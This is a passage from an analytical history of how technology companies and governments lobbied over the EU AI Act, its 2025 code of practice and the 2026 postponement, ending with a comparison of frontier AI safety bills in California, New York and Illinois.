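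The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept the high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" but left the Commission to adapt them later. It also kept the clause on foreseeable misuse, although OpenAI had sent the Council its criticism of the clause, with substitute wording, in time to influence its position.

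Lobbying may have contributed to the Council's delay. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) says that the delay followed an intense push by large technology companies to pass responsibility to the businesses using their models. The US government also argued against the requirements. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) describes a paper in which American officials said that the requirements would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" for providers who cannot see how customers use a system. That difficulty was real, and it would have given the Council a reason to wait even without lobbying.

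### Parliament's foundation models

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recalls that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Parliament was therefore still considering the idea that OpenAI had argued against six months earlier. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all".

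Companies responded quickly. Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings about AI that month, the most in any month of 2023 that Corporate Europe Observatory examined. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told the Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft's ethics staff had pressed for voluntary commitments. Microsoft asked the Commission for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to the minutes of one meeting. On 31 March OpenAI showed Commission officials ChatGPT's safety features.

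On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted a version of the Act that no longer treated general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Its Article 28b created a separate category of "foundation models", a term that Stanford researchers had introduced for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Providers of these models would have to identify and reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, and bring in independent experts. Providers of models that generated text or images would also have to disclose that the content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

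Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the lobbying appeared to have worked, and the order of events supports that conclusion. The negotiators proposed a high-risk label, companies held many meetings with Parliament, and the label was dropped. But the negotiators also needed votes from members who shared Voss's doubts, and Article 28b put duties on model developers that neither the Commission nor the Council had proposed. Stanford researchers found that most providers would not have met those duties. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the new category, which could mean that it had asked for the change or that it preferred the change to the alternative.

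TIME reported that lawmakers made amendments OpenAI had proposed. This was true of Parliament's text, which TIME called final although six months of negotiation still lay ahead. As far as the published documents show, OpenAI sent its white paper only to the Commission and the Council, but the clause on human-like text was in Parliament's draft. OpenAI probably made the same case to members of Parliament in its meetings with them, but the white paper is weak evidence of how the clause came to be removed.

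### Google, Microsoft and Meta in the final negotiations

The Commission, Parliament and Council started negotiating a common text in June 2023. Their talks were closed, but the Swedish government released papers it had received from companies. In early September Google wrote that the Act should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach but wanted negotiators to delete its references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with the three institutions' wording side by side, as in the negotiators' working document. In the fourth column, where the agreed text would go, Meta had entered "Meta's suggestion".

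All three companies opposed publishing summaries of copyrighted training data. Google and Microsoft also wanted to limit the transparency rules to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes alone, which would have left out chatbots' written answers.

By October negotiators were considering tiers. The strictest rules, including regular checks by independent auditors, would apply to "very capable foundation models" that go beyond the state of the art. The press reported this on 17 October, but a Microsoft paper dated four days earlier already argued for "focusing only on the most capable category of models", so the company had probably heard about the talks from someone inside. Microsoft and Google were the two largest corporate lobbyists in Brussels, but within days of Microsoft's paper Google asked negotiators to reject the top tier altogether.

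### November 2023: France, Germany and Italy

Three governments posed the most serious challenge to the tiers. Two of them, France and Germany, each had a young company that built its own large models and had excellent access to ministers.

Arthur Mensch and two colleagues founded Mistral in Paris on 28 April 2023. Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, was also a co-founder and its public affairs adviser. Just over two months later, Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department responsible for the Act. Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote in a post afterwards that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state's highest authority announce something based on it the next. Polu did not specify the announcement, so his post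 is better evidence of access than of influence on the Act.

Cédric O was a controversial choice. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former colleagues in the government, and critics pointed out that in 2022, as a minister, he had said "we need more regulation". He later helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. PYMNTS reported that French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused him and Mistral of shaping the government's position.

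The German AI company Aleph Alpha had funding from the software company SAP and the engineering group Bosch. On 17 August 2023, its entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2023) listed the EU AI Act as a subject of its lobbying and the chancellor's office and ministries among its contacts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. In lobbying papers obtained by LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha argued that the Act should regulate applications and not models. The German government took the same view, but Microsoft had already taken it in March, and the Commission had in effect taken it in 2021.

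Officials from France, Germany and Italy met industry representatives in October to discuss cooperation on AI. At a Council working group around 10 November, governments opposed any rules on foundation models, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* calls this a "sudden U-turn". Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, said that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

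France, Germany and Italy then put their case in an unsigned discussion paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would only be required to publish a model card, a document describing a model's workings, capabilities and limits. There would be no penalties at first, but governments could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the problem.

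The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", which is odd if they only wanted to shield national companies, since it would have put the heaviest duties on OpenAI and Google and largely spared Mistral. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they rejected it partly because they worried that customers would trust smaller European developers less if the rules bound only the large ones. Mistral also intended to build larger models, so the top tier could eventually have applied to it.

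The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. It used a new term, "general-purpose AI models", and distinguished these models from the systems that companies build on them, as the three governments had also suggested. The talks were still stuck on 27 November, but negotiators reached a deal in December after sessions lasting about 36 hours.

### The final law

Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024, and Regulation 2024/1689 came into force on 1 August. It keeps the four levels of risk for AI systems and adds what *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls a "parallel governance track" for general-purpose models. The track covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

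Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has to write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties, unless their models present a "systemic risk" (*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, 2024).

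The systemic-risk category is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). Reaching that threshold would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold or add models that fall below it. Providers in this category must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect their models against theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

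According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold in early 2024. The group called the deal a major victory for large technology companies because it dropped most of the duties Parliament had proposed. But other developers' models would exceed the threshold in time, as companies spent more on training.

The three governments won less than many reports suggested. They had opposed any binding law on models and any division into tiers, but the final law contains both. They did get the separation of models from systems and a role for codes, although a code of practice under the Act is only a way to show compliance with legal duties. Their request for an initial period without penalties nearly succeeded, because the duties on models applied from August 2025 but the Commission could not fine providers until August 2026.

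Negotiators were already planning in October to reserve the strictest rules for the most capable models, so the governments did not cause that change with their November paper. They may have caused two later changes. In October the plan included regular checks by independent auditors, but the final law lets a provider of a systemic-risk model do its own testing. The Spanish government, which chaired the Council, had also proposed to abolish the exemptions for open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. The final law contains an exemption, which suited Mistral because it published models that anyone could download. Macron had lobbied for the exemption, but so had LAION, a German non-profit that supports open-source AI.

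### What became of the requests

| Request | Who asked | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | No such status; new duties for foundation models | No such status; new duties for general-purpose models |
| No high-risk status for producing human-like text | OpenAI | Clause gone | Clause gone; providers must mark generated content |
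| Exemptions for minor uses in education and hiring | OpenAI | Exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk | Similar exemption, with four conditions to choose from |
| No new assessment after safety updates | OpenAI | Only if the provider had planned the change | Only if the provider had planned the change |
| Companies keep their own record when they claim an exemption, instead of notifying authorities | Microsoft | Notification required | Own record, shown on request, plus an entry in an EU database |
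| No compulsory independent experts | Microsoft | Experts required | Providers may test their own models |
| No summary of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Summary required | Summary of all training content required |
| Transparency rules that leave out text | Google, Microsoft | Text covered | Text covered |

OpenAI got its three main requests in both Parliament's text and the final law. The first kept GPT-4 out of the high-risk category, but the model was instead placed in the strictest class of a new regime, with duties that OpenAI had not asked for.

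The Act's rules on human-like text roughly match what OpenAI's white paper had recommended. Lawmakers expanded the old Article 52, now Article 50, so that providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. This is the closest match between OpenAI's advice and the law, but Article 52 already dealt with the same problem, so any careful drafter could have noticed the overlap without that advice.

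For education and hiring, the exemption covers listed systems that do a "narrow procedural task", improve work that a person has finished, look for patterns in past decisions or do preparatory work. A chatbot that a teacher uses to draft exam questions should qualify. The law also replaced "advertising vacancies" with placing targeted job advertisements, so the wording no longer describes writing a job description. Leufer told TIME that the version in Parliament's text "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". None of the wording is OpenAI's, though, and the Council's position of December 2022 had already exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Council's Czech chair was working on that position in the same months that OpenAI wrote its paper. Uber had also complained about the employment category.

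Microsoft has the stronger claim to have influenced a particular change. Parliament wanted companies that claimed an exemption to notify the authorities. Microsoft told governments that companies should instead assess themselves and show the result on request. The final law takes this approach and adds public registration. Microsoft's influence is plausible because it made this fairly specific proposal before negotiators settled the text, which then moved towards it. But Microsoft argued that the authorities lacked the staff to read every notification, and governments may have needed little persuading because they would have to pay those staff. Negotiators kept the exemption despite criticism from more than a hundred civil society groups and Parliament's own legal service.

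The companies lost on copyright. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the summary of training data in writing and proposed detailed amendments, but the final law made the summary broader. Anyone who argues that large technology companies got what they wanted from the Act has to explain this defeat and their defeat on transparency for written text.

### Other explanations

The release of ChatGPT best explains why the law covers models at all, since Parliament wrote Article 28b within months of it. The Council had proposed rules on general-purpose systems before the release, so ChatGPT made an existing technical argument urgent. Cédric O told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that the Commission woke up after Elon Musk's open letter on AI risks in the spring of 2023 and began to regulate the technology itself (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026).

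O also told the inquiry that his positions had not changed "one iota", and that the rules he objected to had entered the text in September 2023. The tiers were added that autumn, but the companies' open letter that he helped to organise in June 2023 had already complained that foundation models "would be heavily regulated". He also said that a developer above the computing threshold must ask for authorisation, but the Act requires it only to notify the Commission. His other answers suggest that he did not oppose all rules. He regretted the later delay to the high-risk requirements, including those covering his new company, which makes AI for children's education.

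National industrial policy could explain the November paper without any lobbying. In April 2023, two months before the first of Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings, an internal memo at the German economy ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI. Habeck said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe, and Fortune (2023) called his government an "enthusiastic champion" of Aleph Alpha. The evidence that lobbying mattered is a little stronger for France, because the French government had drafted rules on general-purpose systems in 2022 and changed course after Mistral appeared. But the reversal was smaller than it sounds, because the government had accepted rules on systems and was now opposing rules on models. Ministers who want a national AI company will listen to one when it exists, so separating their ambitions from Mistral's arguments would require French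 negotiating instructions from the spring of 2023, before the company had much to say.

American companies may have benefited from Mistral's lobbying. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, people involved in the negotiations noticed that Microsoft, Google and others lobbied less towards the end. In February 2024 Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership that included a €15 million investment. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that their talks had coincided with Mistral's campaign. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had acted as a front. The question was fair given the overlap, but Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules and would probably have lobbied for them without Microsoft.

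Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials during most of 2023. Civil society groups had only 12 of them, while Google alone had ten. Yet groups such as the Future of Life Institute had called for rules on general-purpose systems since at least May 2022, and the final law contains them. The fights over how strict those rules would be happened late and in private, and campaigners lost most of them. Campaigners did better earlier, when officials were deciding whether to have such rules, though ChatGPT's release makes it hard to judge how much they influenced that decision.

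The last explanation is that legislators were worried about smaller firms. ALLAI had cited this concern in arguing that the Act should cover large models, so that small businesses would not have to check models they had not built. The same concern was one reason France, Germany and Italy opposed a stricter tier for the largest developers. The final text partly meets ALLAI's demand by requiring developers to inform the businesses that build on their models, but it keeps the tier that the three governments opposed.

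Mistral's view of the Act has shifted. In early 2024 Mensch told Le Monde that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis, of Aleph Alpha, said that "a lot of work" had brought "significant improvements on the finish line". In May 2026, according to *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that Mistral employed five people on compliance. He said a company of about a thousand people could afford this, but a new founder would find it frightening. He also said that technology regulation favours large companies, and that American companies have many more lobbyists in Brussels and win there.

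## The EU code of practice and the postponement of the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act left it to the code of practice to settle in detail which "systemic risks" the providers of the most capable models had to assess and how much testing would be enough. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to prove its compliance in some other way. The code gave the companies another chance to influence the rules, and this time officials needed their signatures, because a code that no major lab signed would have been of little use.

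### Who wrote the code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the rules on models, appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, took written comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

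Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, fifteen American companies made up nearly half of a reported list of invitees. About 350 other organisations took part mainly in large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand, voted on which should be answered, and could respond to speakers only with emojis. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never got one, so its secretary general copied names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

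The European Commission justified the providers' workshops by calling providers the "main addressees of the Code". The Act supports this, since it gives providers the leading role in drawing up a code and other groups a supporting one, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also concludes. Providers know their models best, and only they can sign. The chairs were free to meet anyone else who asked, and when the third draft came out, the Commission said the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. These are good reasons for talking to the companies, but they don't explain why other participants never saw the minutes, according to the investigation's sources. Google, by contrast, told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by number of participants.

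In June 2025, while the chairs were finishing the text in private, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that the Commission had given a few American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, so he was in a position to know, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no source for the claim. If true, this matters more than the workshops, because comments on an unpublished text are very hard to trace.

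Campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that groups including Corporate Europe Observatory were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and nobody has produced a summary that misrepresented a comment.

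### From the second draft to the final text

The best evidence that companies changed the code concerns discrimination. The chairs' second draft would have required providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, including large-scale, illegal discrimination, but only to consider additional risks. Google and Microsoft sent member states papers that asked, in identical wording, for the assessment of discrimination to become optional, and the third draft made it optional.

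The evidence of company influence in this case is strong by the standards of process tracing. The companies' request was on record, they had been meeting the drafters, and the text then changed exactly as they had asked. But the chairs could have reached the same result by reading the Act closely. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by a digital rights group, called this reading too narrow and pointed out that the Act's preamble names harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. The chairs could say why they made the change, but they signed declarations that forbid them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

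The companies made broader gains on copyright. Google and Microsoft complained that earlier drafts would "reverse the burden of proof". Under the second draft, a developer would carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets it got from others, but under the third it would only make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. A ban on infringing uses of a model became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

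Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, some of whom had helped write the Act, protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. According to ANSA (2025), they accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that Parliament and the Council had agreed. Fortune (2025) reported that they linked the changes to lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

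The companies lost some of what they had won by March. The law firm Freshfields judged that the final copyright chapter "significantly raises the bar for compliance" compared with the third draft. But discrimination did not return to the compulsory list of risks. The final *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories with the most capable models always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP.

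### Who signed

The companies' main leverage was the threat not to sign the code. A campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati similarly complained that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by how many big American companies signed it.

Kroet reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies had signed the code at the start, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which it could do because the chairs had published the code as three separate chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that xAI must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

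Meta refused to sign the code. It had signalled this in February, five months before the final text, which suggests that it objected more to the idea of the code than to the remaining details. In July its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) explained in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta still has to obey the Act and can expect closer scrutiny than the signatories. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

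Nemitz and Oueslati had suggested that the Commission deal with holdouts by giving the code "general validity", which would make it the official measure of compliance for companies that had not signed. In 2026 the EU removed the Commission's power to do this in the same package that delayed the high-risk rules. The reason given in the preamble is that codes have limited legal effect and so do not need formal approval. Meta benefits from the change, whether or not it asked for it.

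### The calls for a pause

Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education were due to apply from August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027.

Governments were asking for a delay before companies sent their best-known letter. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April the US Mission to the EU told the Commission that the code was too burdensome and, according to Bloomberg, also pressed for a pause in applying the Act. At a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, Poland suggested a possible pause and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, IAPP reported. The Commission said in June that it was open to a pause if compliance tools were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus,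 ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

On 3 July nearly 50 heads of European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop". Most of the well-known companies were manufacturers and other large users of AI, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy, according to heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. Mistral was the only frontier lab in that group. Silicon Canals reported that the letter covered both the high-risk rules and the duties on models, which were due to start a month later. More than 30 founders and backers of European start-ups criticised the Act in a separate letter.

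The Commission replied that it would not offer a general grace period at that stage, and the duties on models began on schedule.

The large American companies submitted their requests that autumn to a consultation on simplifying EU digital law. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, quotes several of them. Meta wanted the EU to pause the whole Act, including enforcement, and then reform it. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, wanted a delay until at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards became available. DigitalEurope, which has both American and European members, asked for the same delay but only for the high-risk rules. *Article by article* quotes no request for a delay from OpenAI or Anthropic, though companies can also make such requests through trade associations.

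### The omnibus and the dates now in force

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. In March 2026, the Council and Parliament each settled on a position that made those deadlines the fixed start dates, so that companies would know when to be ready.

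Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. The dates below come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

| Duty | Original start | Start under the amended Act |
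|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
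| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The package, which its critics describe as deregulation, also made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

### Did the companies cause the delay?

The companies asked for a pause in a July letter, and the Commission proposed one in November. The letter may have influenced that proposal, but it cannot have been the source of the idea, because the Commission had already said in June that it might accept a delay, after two member states and the US government had asked for one.

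The official reason for the delay, that technical standards were late, is well supported. Standards describe how a company can meet a legal requirement in practice, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, when the others were still in development. Without the omnibus, the high-risk rules would have taken effect before any standard was finished.

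The late standards also explain why the EU postponed some duties and not others. The July letter asked for two years' relief from both the high-risk rules and the duties on models. The EU postponed only the high-risk rules, for which the standards were missing. It left the duties on models unchanged, since companies already had the code of practice to work from. If corporate pressure had been decisive, the EU would probably have eased the duties on models too, because Meta and the US government wanted that most.

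Companies may have contributed to the delay in the standards, because their employees help to write them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that civil society made up only 9% of the committee responsible. This makes deliberate delay possible but is not evidence that it happened. A company would want the standards early if it expected the rules to start on time, but could wait if it hoped for a postponement.

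Many governments had been slow to set up national authorities, which the omnibus also cites as a reason for the delay. Those governments then voted for the delay in the Council. The Commission was behind too. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft when the EU published the omnibus, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Europe's worry about its competitiveness is harder to separate from lobbying. By February 2025 the Commission was dropping a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and Virkkunen had promised to apply the Act in an "innovation-friendly" way. The omnibus was part of a wider programme of cutting rules, including those on data protection. The companies had long argued that Europe regulated too much and may have helped to create this worry, but economists and governments also contributed to it for their own reasons.

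American trade pressure explains the outcome less well. Washington complained mainly about the code and the treatment of American technology companies, and the duties that most directly affect the American labs started on time. The pressure may have done more to soften the code. Several of the changes came in the third draft, weeks after the tariff threat, but the companies were also lobbying for them during those weeks.

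The delay in standards required some response, but postponement was not the only option. The Commission could have written its own technical specifications, as the Act allows when standards fail, or regulators could have started the rules on time and been lenient about early mistakes. Company pressure probably had its greatest effect on the choice among these options. The Commission's original plan to begin the countdown to the rules only when standards were ready resembled what DigitalEurope had requested, but it also followed from a condition the Commission itself had set in June, and the Council and Parliament rejected it. The companies most likely strengthened a case for delay that already existed because the standards were missing.

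### Who gained what

European manufacturers gained more from the omnibus than the frontier labs did. The July letter had complained of overlapping regulations, and the EU responded by taking machinery out of most of the Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so AI meant only for convenience or efficiency in a product can be high-risk only if its failure would endanger people or property.

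The labs and their trade associations had mixed results. Google asked for permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models, which the Act had allowed only for high-risk systems. The proposal and the final law both granted this, though legislators restored the requirement, dropped in the proposal, that the use be "strictly" necessary. The trade associations DigitalEurope and Dot Europe wanted to end the public registration of systems that a company has exempted from the high-risk category by its own assessment. The Commission proposed deleting this duty, but the final law keeps it with a shorter form. A study that covers only the Commission's proposal, as the January 2026 comparison by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had to, would count the deletion as a win for the companies.

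*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) presents nearly the opposite view from the campaigners'. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. That is right for most duties, but for some products the delay will be permanent. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new start date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Act already had this grace period, and the later start date extends it to hiring tools and exam software that first go on sale during the additional 16 months.

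## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed four bills on the danger that a very powerful AI model could help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Because the bills address the same subject, they allow a rough comparison of how laws turn out under different pressure from companies. The EU passed only one AI Act, so it allows no such comparison.

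California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the earliest bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed a lighter successor, SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The table shows the final version of each bill.

| Bill | Developers covered | Safety testing or framework | Liability for harm | Audits | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | Start |
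|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Safety plan before training, tests before release, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Duty to take reasonable care | Yes, independent | 72 hours | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, and a report on each new model | None added | None | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million | January 2026 |
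| RAISE Act, New York | Over $500 million in revenue | Published framework | None added | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Over $500 million in revenue | Published framework | None added | Every year, independent | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

The California entries mostly follow the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of 11 September, which compares the two bills. For Illinois, the penalties and dates come from the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), and the 72-hour deadline comes from the news aggregator Particle News. Latham & Watkins and another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), both say that most of the Illinois law starts in 2027, though the Daily Herald reported that all of it starts in 2028.

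### SB 1047 and the companies' letters

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The June version of the bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to set thresholds and accredit auditors, according to an analysis that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies renting out very large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were. The state could also have sued a developer for breaking the rules even if its model had not yet harmed anyone.

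Meta and Google opposed the bill outright. In a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's Rob Sherman objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to duties he considered unrealistic for open-source providers, who let anyone download and alter their models. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Newsday reported that both companies wanted rules for people who use AI to do harm, not for developers. Google had made a similar argument about the EU AI Act.

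Neither company proposed many changes that legislators could adopt. Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, a letter offering to support the bill if she accepted a long list of amendments. Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would write and publish their own safety plans, and the state would no longer judge those plans in advance. The state would step in before a catastrophe only if a company had no plan, lied about it, failed to carry it out or posed an imminent danger. If a catastrophe happened, a court would weigh the quality of the plan in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

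Wicks's committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with those changes and with the law that California passed a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after 15 August 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
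|---|---|---|
| Little enforcement before harm occurs | Penalties only for harm or imminent danger; earlier court orders still possible | Penalties for breaking disclosure and reporting duties |
| Quality of the safety plan counts towards "reasonable care" | Adopted | No liability rule |
| No Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but an existing agency took over its main powers | No such agency |
| No rule on uniform prices for computing power and models | Adopted | No such rule |
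| No perjury penalty | Adopted | No such penalty |
| No need to specify every test before training starts | Adopted | Summary of assessments due at release |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Rejected | No such checks |
| Whistleblower protection for employees only, on fewer subjects | Lighter duties for contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks; no contractors |
| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Rejected | 15 days |

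Amendments made 23 days after Anthropic's requests brought the bill closer to what the company had asked for. Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Such direct evidence of a company's influence is rare in AI policy. The clause on reasonable care is the closest match, because it follows Anthropic's idea almost exactly and none of the other companies' letters contained anything like it.

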